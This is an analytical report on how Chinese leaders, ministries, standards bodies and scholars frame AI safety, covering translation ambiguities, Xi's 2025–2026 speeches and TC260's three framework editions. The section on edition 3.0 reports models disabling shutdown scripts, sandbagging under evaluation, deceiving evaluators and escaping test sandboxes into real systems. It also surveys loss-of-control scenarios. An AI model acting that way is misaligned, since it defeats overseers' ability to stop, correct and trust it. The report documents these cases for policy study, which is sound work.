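# Chinese perspectives on AI safety and catastrophic risk

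## Who speaks for China on AI risk, and what does anquan mean?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and the Chinese state has regulated AI services since 2021. Officials, scientists and executives in China also talk about disasters that such systems might one day cause. Their terms sometimes match those of their Western counterparts and sometimes only seem to. Foreign observers disagree about how much of this talk to believe, partly because they quote speakers of very unequal authority as "China", and partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

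Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control. In catastrophic misuse, people use a model to help cause such harm, for instance by developing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. A developer that releases open weights publishes its model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and no one can recall the copies.

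### The speakers

The Communist Party stands above the Chinese state, so the views that count most are those of Xi Jinping, who is the party's general secretary and the country's president, and of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders around him. They seldom speak publicly about AI at length. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments from July 2026, points out that Xi gave his richest earlier speeches on AI in Politburo study sessions, and the public sees only summaries of these. His keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is unusually good evidence because the full text is public, in Chinese and in official English.

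Several ministries share responsibility for AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department, which helps explain its priorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry's growth and guides its main AI alliance. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms in 2021 that included a call to keep AI always under human control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this as the first significant appearance of such worries in Chinese policy. The Foreign Ministry presents China's position abroad, preferably through the United Nations. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in 2025 that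 the head of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has also spoken on AI.

Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260 as the CAC's means of keeping its influence while it holds back from new binding law. In 2026 the committee set up a working group solely for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from bodies including the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the police ministry. Zhou, who warns of runaway AI, therefore writes standards with an official who investigates cybercrime.

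Besides the ministries, China has research bodies that the state owns or funds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry, tests models and writes reports. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and evaluates them for dangerous abilities. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security, writes about AI as a geopolitical issue. Such bodies overlap with government. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated a CAICT report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* and found that its four authors came from CAICT, the AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

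Chinese universities have more influence and less independence than a Western reader might expect. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to high-level leaders, in a system where university presidents are generally party officials. Tsinghua University in Beijing matters most here. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, teaches there, as does Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs its centre for international security. When one of them warns of catastrophe, the warning comes from within the establishment but is not government policy.

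Companies speak for themselves, within limits. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through the industry alliance. Companies have the least political authority of anyone on this list, but they have the most direct control over what the models do.

Much of what English readers know about Chinese AI safety comes through one organisation, Concordia AI. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia described it as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Besides its newsletter, it publishes the yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report and, according to AI Safety in China, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models and holds its own forum at WAIC. Ng is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia therefore takes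 part in the events it reports, and it has reason to want Chinese safety work to flourish and foreigners to notice it. Its evidence shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since most of it consists of public documents that any reader of Chinese can check. But a newsletter about AI safety in China will cover the officials who mention safety and leave out those who don't.

### The weight of a text

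Chinese texts on AI also differ in weight. The order below is a rough one, from the most politically authoritative to the least.

| Kind of text | Issued by | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi | WAIC keynote, July 2026 | Sets direction for all officials; no legal force |
| Party decision | Central Committee | Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | Sets the agenda for ministries and lawmakers |
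| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | Binds everyone |
| Regulation | CAC, usually with other ministries | Rule on AI companions, April 2026 | Binds the services it covers |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Labelling of AI-generated content, 2025 | Binds on technical detail |
| Voluntary standard or framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, sometimes with teeth |
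| Expert opinion | Scholars, think tanks | Draft AI laws by law professors | None |

The top two rows could change places. Ng counts documents from plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee held once or twice a year, among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The 2024 plenum resolution proposed oversight systems to ensure the anquan of AI, and the official study materials, whose editors included Xi, grouped the subject with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. This is a strong sign that the leadership considers the subject important, but it gives companies almost no practical guidance.

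Law should fill the gap, but so far it mostly doesn't. China has no comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* recounts that the government announced plans for one in 2023, a legislative official later suggested a preference for existing rules and local trials, and by 2026 a third group of scholars had published its own proposal. The revised Cybersecurity Law includes a new clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. Binding rules instead come from the CAC, one type of service at a time. The CAC and four other agencies issued the latest rules, for companion chatbots, in April 2026.

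Lower-ranking documents can have more practical effect than their political rank suggests. Providers must assess their generative AI services before filing them with the CAC, and in 2024 those self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document that had no legal force of its own. A "voluntary" text can therefore determine what engineers test. In the same document, issued in February 2024, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but did not explain how to test for them. TC260 then began to turn the document into a national standard, which ranks higher, and Ng noted that the first draft left out the long-term risks. Chinese institutions use non-binding texts to try out ideas, and a concern raised in one may not carry over into a higher-ranking document.

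Expert opinion is not binding, but it belongs in the table. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi's pronouncements, and that a "world of ideas" helps to inspire and frame it. It is hard to tell which ideas are gaining influence.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) makes the most direct claim to represent China on frontier risk. Its origins go back to November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and invited China despite some fierce objections. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology came with a delegation of academics, and China signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier models. At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government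 bodies that test such models. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 ten members formed an international network in San Francisco, without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the guesses people made at the time about China's absence, from bureaucratic friction in Beijing to deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and concludes that the reason remains unclear.

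Chinese scientists had wanted an institute for some time. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace the first public enthusiasm to a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024. During the months of manoeuvring that followed, rival institutions sprang up in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to belong to a Chinese institute. In September, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official launch came in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit.

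CnAISDA is a coalition of eight founding members: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry with little background in AI. The Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes that had opened in 2024 were not founding members. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose among competing claimants, but it left CnAISDA with hardly any substance of its own. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget there, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported the same that October. The British institute, by comparison, started with a budget of £50 million a year and over 100 full-time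 staff. It also tests frontier models itself, whereas in China some of the member institutions do so under their own names. CnAISDA's link to the state is also unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but did not say from which part of the government.

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the new intergovernmental body China was planning, now the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That has not happened yet. In July 2026, the day after Xi announced that WAICO had been established, CnAISDA held a closed workshop on frontier risk for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes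 around the world. CnAISDA remains what it was at the start, a Tsinghua-based point of contact for foreigners.

Even the name is diplomatic, with "Safety and Development" in English but "Development and Anquan" (发展与安全) in Chinese.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety, or freedom from accidents and malfunctions, and security, or protection from someone who means harm. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全). When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers saw a change of priorities, but the two names can be identical in Chinese.

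Translators still have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices have changed over time. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the AI anquan of a Chinese think tank's white paper as "AI Security", although the paper's discussion begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and mentions of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which an English reader would associate with safety. By 2025 Ding was writing "safety/security". The title of the national standard for generative AI contains anquan twice, and *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET at Georgetown University, renders the first as "security" and the second as "safety".

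Anquan is also a political term. In April 2014 Xi announced a doctrine officially translated as the holistic approach to national security. Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* explains that the doctrine was meant to extend national security beyond armies and borders to "non-traditional" threats, which soldiers cannot deal with but which could hurt the country as badly as a military defeat. Xi's 2014 list of security fields included nuclear and ecological security but not AI. The list has since grown to 20 fields, and Our China Story, a website on Chinese affairs, includes "Artificial Intelligence Security" among them, along with biosecurity and data security. The doctrine treats the people's security as the goal and political security, meaning above all the party's hold on power, as the foundation. An official who writes about AI anquan is therefore using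 a term that is already part of state doctrine, whatever danger he has in mind.

Anquan most often appears in the phrase "development and anquan", which means that officials should give equal weight to growth and protection. The phrase can accompany either tighter or looser regulation. For example, a 2023 draft regulation on generative AI was restrictive, and the call for equal emphasis on development and anquan appeared only in the final version, which loosened controls.

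Xi's WAIC speech shows how much depends on a translator's choice. Near the beginning he asks: 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The official English is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" In the newsletter Sinocism's edited machine translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the line is "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?"

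If anquan means "security" here, the sentence is about an enemy who might tamper with the algorithm, steal it, or cut off the foreign chips it runs on, and the natural remedies are vetting, defence and domestic supply. If it means "safety", the concern is that the algorithm itself might decide wrongly or do something nobody intended, and the remedies are testing, human oversight and a way to switch it off. Both translations are faithful. The preceding question, on how people are to live with machines that begin to think, favours "safety", but nothing in the sentence itself shows which is meant.

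A later paragraph of the speech uses anquan five times. Xi first asks that AI be 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") and that countries strengthen the anquan "bottom line". These sentences also deal with misuse and human control, and "safe" would fit as well as "secure" in both places. He then objects to governments that stretch the concept of national anquan and put their own anquan above that of others, which is plainly a criticism of American policy. Here only "security" makes sense, though a Chinese listener hears the same word throughout.

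The official English of the speech has no fixed rule for any of this:

| Chinese | Word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | how to guarantee anquan | "How to ensure security" |
| 安全可控 | anquan and controllable | "secure and controllable" |
| 安全底线 | anquan bottom line | "line of security" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | anquan, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight to development and anquan | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |

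The fourth row has "secure" in place of "reliable". China Daily, a state newspaper, has used "safe, reliable and controllable" for what looks like the same stock phrase. The summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) uses another variant, "safety and security, and controllability". The last row matters most, because Xi's Chinese balances two goals against each other, while the English mentions only the emphasis on safety and security. People who quote the English as proof of how highly Beijing ranks AI safety are therefore attributing to Xi something he did not quite say.

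Scholars interpret this ambiguity in opposite ways. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that the loosely defined term has begun to cover international concerns, including existential risk. China Media Project replies that the standards behind the word still put the party's political security first, and that foreigners who see convergence are reading their own meaning into it. Both claims can be true, because a term this broad can cover new concerns while still covering old ones. The specific risks that a text lists under anquan are usually a better guide to what it means than the word itself.

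### Kekong and shikong

The word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", is also ambiguous. Arcesati distinguishes at least three senses in Chinese AI policy: political control, cybersecurity, and a preference for domestic technology. The third appears in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable", a standard phrase for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. AI safety researchers would recognise a fourth sense, in which people can direct a system and stop it. "Secure and controllable AI" might therefore describe a model that follows its operators' instructions or one that runs on Huawei chips.

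*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is the negative of the pair and an equally ordinary word, which can also describe a skidding car. Xi used it at WAIC when he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", which Arcesati believes to be his first known use of the term for AI specifically. It is unclear from the Chinese phrase who would lose control of what. Xi asked more plainly in the same speech that AI always remain under human control (人类控制), though he may have meant this broadly. On Arcesati's reading, an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech leaned towards a notion of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI, which a society could lose even if its machines always obeyed orders.

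## What have China's top leaders said about AI risk?

Chinese leaders spoke of keeping AI safe for nearly eight years before Xi publicly used the words "loss of control" about it. These statements began with a Politburo study session in 2018. At these sessions, an academic or official lectures the Politburo on one subject, Xi gives a speech, and Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary that foreign specialists call a readout. In 2018 Xi called for the "healthy development" of AI, and the readout contained the phrase 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", which leaders still use. The Third Plenum resolution of July 2024 added a call for oversight systems, which gave ministries a concrete task.

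Xi's tone became more urgent in April 2025, when the Politburo held its second session on AI. He spoke of "unprecedented" opportunities for development and "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out, in comments collected by DigiChina, that the leadership had never called AI risks unprecedented before. The readout also had a whole paragraph on safety, where such documents usually have a sentence or two. Xi wanted systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with faster work on laws, policies, norms for the use of AI and ethical guidelines. He has since repeated much of this list nearly word for word.

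It is hard to tell which dangers Xi had in mind. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout did not mention large language models or agents, let alone AGI, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an old-school machine learning researcher who worked on computer vision. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks. Xi also asked for AI chips and software that are *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), meaning independent of foreign suppliers, so "controllable" had two meanings in the same session. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read this demand as a direct response to American technology controls and thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat.

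### January 2026 and the missing word

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a session on "future industries". In October 2025 the party's Fourth Plenum had picked out several of these as new sources of growth, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). Xi called them the main direction for future industries under the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. He has since presented the plan to foreign audiences mainly as a list of opportunities.

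In CSIS's English version of the readout from the January session, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". About four months later, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, printed his full speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), which lists the risks as 技术失控 ("technology out of control"), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. Xi had therefore spoken to the Politburo in January about technology getting out of control, but the readout omitted this.

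Xi may have used similar words in 2018 or 2025 in passages that Xinhua did not publish, so anything he says about AI risk is best described as a "first known use." The significance of the January phrase would also be easy to overstate, because it covers fusion and brain implants as much as AI. It comes in the last of Xi's five points, after planning, research, companies and financial support, and the sentence ends with the aim of creating a good environment for innovation and industry.

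According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), the current Politburo has devoted about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Trivium China also reported that the balance between AI development and its security risks featured prominently at a 20 January session for ministerial-level officials at the Central Party School, which trains senior cadres.

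### The speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened his first WAIC keynote with four questions for humanity: how to get along with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee anquan when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide between countries keeps widening. The first is an unusual question for a head of state, but his answer was conventional. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always remain under human control.

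He then made four points, on open innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On risk, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. The official English version uses "secondary" for "derivative". The terms match TC260's framework, which sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as unpredictable model behaviour. Application risks come from how people use it, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society and humanity. Xi did not name application risks, but he called for measures against abuse and malicious use, which largely overlap with them. He also repeated the April 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

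Xi mentions loss of control only near the end, in a sentence that is stronger in Chinese than in English. The official translation says that, "with AI advancing at a staggering speed", people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi's Chinese original, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), uses a "the more … the more" construction to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the measures against loss of control must improve. The idea that precaution should keep pace with capability is close to what many Western safety advocates ask for, though Xi did not suggest that anyone slow down. He uses the same construction to say that regulators must judge the degree of oversight more precisely, which warns equally against regulating too heavily and too little.

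Xi's comments on safety impressed some foreign listeners. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Triolo recalls a leading AI safety researcher joking that they "could have been written by me". Xi's specific commitments, however, were all about spreading the use of AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, cooperation centres for AI applications with six regional and international groupings, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. He made no commitments to test models or pay for safety research.

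Xi's first point, before any mention of risk, was that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This is hard to reconcile with the demand that AI always remain under human control, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Xi did not try to resolve this tension. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, concluded that China was not ready to give up open source yet, whatever its safety concerns.

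The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a long summary the same day. It keeps "always under human control" but omits the sentence on loss of control. This may be ordinary trimming, since the surrounding lines are mostly rhetorical. Still, whoever shortened the text evidently did not think Xi's most quoted phrase abroad was the main news for Chinese readers.

### Specialists' readings

Arcesati, who identified the phrase "inherent risks" as a first, finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. She considers the phrase the best hint that they might, because it suggests concern about flaws in a model's design as well as about malicious users.

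Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more struck by the prominence of the passage. She says leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or give it a dutiful mention among other governance topics. Xi had also given AI safety more substantive attention a few days earlier, she adds, at a national conference on science and technology. Lu thinks Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general models on which applications run) as a distant matter while their own models lagged. Now that these models are approaching the frontier, she argues, a country that wants to lead has to engage with the concerns other countries share. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

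Xi put risk last of five points in January and second of four in July, which fits Lu's account, but the occasions were different. In January he was talking to the Politburo about industry, while in July he was opening an event whose full title included "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", where he was very unlikely to put risk last.

Schaefer reads the speech as a sign that China will tighten regulation at home, most likely through more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release. She may be right, but the wording is weak evidence for this, because Xi addressed the passage on laws and emergency systems to all countries. When he turned to China, he said it was already improving its laws and norms, and he listed the same items he had set the Politburo as a task in April 2025.

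After that earlier session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment similarly took Xi's directives as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Fifteen months later, China had new rules for particular services but still no general AI law. Wagner and Zhou were more accurate in 2025, writing that the speech amplified China's existing position rather than redirecting it.

Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, came away from WAIC with a similar impression. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese AI labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He does not name his contacts. A speech given that same week could not yet have changed anyone's work, but the labs had had more than a year to respond to the earlier warning of "unprecedented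 risks".

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi also stressed human control when he talked to the Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after he met Donald Trump in Beijing in May. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries were leading nations in AI, with the ability and the responsibility to keep its development "always under human control", quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

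Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts, but Xinhua's contains only the general principle, so the military agreement rests so far on Bessent's statement.

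On the same day, Xi addressed the leaders of all the APEC economies. In that speech, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community* (2026), he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and said governments should encourage the broad application of AI. He did not mention any risk from it. The day before, in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he had told business leaders that cooperation on AI could help drive growth. A year earlier, however, in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), he had asked the APEC summit in South Korea to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Safety did come up in Shenzhen. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reported that, according to Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, members had discussed the safe deployment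 of AI in depth.

Xi may see human control of AI as mainly a matter for the two countries with the strongest models, which is roughly what he said in Washington. It is also a convenient subject to raise with a rival, and he would say the same thing for either reason. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes his hospitality as an attempt to slow the chip dispute.

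### Development comes first

When Xi pairs development with anquan, development comes first. He varies the verb and the amount of space that risk receives.

| Occasion | How Xi related the two | Place of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo, April 2025 | "Unprecedented" opportunities, then "unprecedented" risks | A paragraph of its own |
| Politburo, January 2026 | 统筹发展和安全, "coordinate development and anquan" | Last of five points |
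| WAIC, July 2026 | 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and anquan" | Second of four points, after innovation and open source |
| APEC leaders, November 2026 | AI as an engine of growth | Absent |
| Meeting with Trump, November 2026 | Safety risks and human control | The main point on AI in Xinhua's account |

*Tongchou* (统筹), the verb Xi used in January, means to plan several things as a whory, and the planner decides how much of each to include. "Equal weight" gives no rule for cases where the two goals conflict, though it sounds firmer. Xi tends to speak as if the two goals need not conflict. At WAIC he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily, and in January he wanted regulation loose enough to keep industry lively while managing it well. An official deciding whether to hold back a powerful but poorly tested model could use these speeches to justify either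 choice.

### What a leader's phrase sets in motion

After Xi gives a speech, party members first study it. Jishou University's *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026) is a booklet for the university party committee's meeting on 26 March 2026, where the first agenda item was the Politburo's January session. The committee members read Xinhua's readout, the version that omits the phrase "technology out of control". Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a similar collection for party branches in one of its schools, contains the party's recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan and Xi's explanation of them. Through meetings like these, a leader's wording reaches people with no special interest in AI. They learn that the subject matters and which words to use for it, but seldom anything about how a model might escape control.

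A phrase from Xi also helps officials who already wanted to act. In April 2025 he called for monitoring and emergency response systems, which Wagner and Zhou pointed out had precedents in the 2021 ethical norms and in a national emergency plan revised that February. TC260 was already sorting risks into inherent and derivative before Xi mentioned them at WAIC. In both cases he gave his authority to ideas from lower-ranking documents. That makes it easier for the officials who wrote them to ask for money and staff, and harder for a rival ministry to dismiss the concern as a foreign fad. TC260 published the third version of its framework two months after the speech.

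Samm Sacks of New America, who was at WAIC, says companies also interpret the careful language officials use on stage, and may gain from following it. But the law does not require companies to follow speeches. Wagner and Zhou doubted in 2025 that Xi's words would speed up new standards much, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Xi did not name a ministry to build the warning and emergency systems, or set a deadline for them, in either January or July 2026.

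## How do state documents treat loss of control and catastrophic misuse?

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition lists risks, along with technical and administrative measures against them. Together, the three editions are the Chinese state's fullest account of how AI might escape control or help someone kill large numbers of people. None of them is law, and it takes some work to find out which parts reach companies' engineers.

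### The three editions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks. It appears under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order, in an entry whose heading places it "in the future". The official English version describes AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), gives a more guarded version, in which nobody could rule out future AI doing these things and competing with humans for control. The measures TC260 proposed against ethical risks were modest compared with this danger. They were to filter training data for prejudice and to fit AI systems in government and critical infrastructure with emergency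 controls.

Edition 2.0 made the scenario more abrupt. AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts gathering resources and copying itself. TC260 also added a principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). According to The Straits Times, an expert later explained in a commentary on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned AI "breaking loose".

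This time the edition also included measures against these risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix that calls for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and to a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the attention to existential risks one of the edition's most important changes. A year later, however, TC260 reported that some systems interfere with stop controls, which makes those controls ineffective.

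That report is in a boxed note in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Citing industry reports, TC260 says that some models, when a user told them to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done. Still others broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 names no model or company, but the last case fits the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Straits Times attributes that intrusion to escaped OpenAI agents.

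The catalogue entry beside the box lists 主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力、拒绝用户指令 ("actively deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions"). TC260 classes these behaviours as inherent risks, a few lines below hallucination. In 2024 they were a matter of speculation about ethics, but TC260 now treats them partly as a known model defect that engineers should fix. Another entry in the same group attributes unreliable safety mechanisms to insufficient 安全对齐 ("safety alignment") during training. The framework isn't proof of what Xi meant by "inherent risks" in July, but the official list of such risks now clearly includes alignment failures.

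Edition 3.0 also addresses larger dangers in three other passages. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement"), meaning that models help improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The first principle now also calls for timely action on risks to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development"), whereas the 2024 version covered only risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The general principles include a promise to 积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则 ("actively study consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks").

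The wording of these passages is cautious. Officials are to watch self-improvement and study norms, and TC260 doesn't say whose agreement would make a consensus. Still, a standards committee doesn't need the phrase "catastrophic risk" to describe ordinary product faults, so the drafters probably meant something like what Western researchers mean by it.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
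| Loss of control | A future ethical risk, last in the catalogue | May follow a sudden leap in intelligence; prevention becomes a principle | Deception and disobedience are flaws in models now; self-improvement needs watching |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | Terrorists may obtain weapons knowledge through AI | General call for norms on catastrophic risk |
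| Open models | Recommended, to secure the supply chain | Criminals may train "malicious models" on them | Users can strip out safeguards, and no one can patch every copy |
| Human survival | Not mentioned | Appears in expert commentary on the new principle | Named in the first principle |
| Typical remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control" | Human approval for an agent's risky actions |

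Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of *shikong* (失控), according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that Fu Ying runs. The glossary distinguishes between a thing no longer working according to its rules and people no longer being able to manage it. In edition 3.0 of TC260's framework, the principle on preventing *shikong* is chiefly about 智能体行为失控, agents whose behaviour goes out of control, and another entry uses the word for a single robot in a warehouse fleet. TC260 uses a different phrase for the larger danger, writing that AI might even 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control"), and counts this among the derivative risks. A reader who searches the framework for 失控 will therefore find mostly malfunctions and may miss the passage about AI escaping human control.

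### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

In edition 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, though it did not include radiological weapons. It said developers should keep sensitive data from these fields out of training and make the end use of their systems easier to trace.

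Edition 2.0 describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. This uses "loss of control" in yet another sense, to mean the escape of know-how rather than of a machine. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. TC260 worried particularly about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, because terrorists might use it to obtain weapons knowledge. One of its countermeasures was again to exclude sensitive data from training. This may limit what a model memorises, but it does little about retrieval, because the model fetches the dangerous document from elsewhere.

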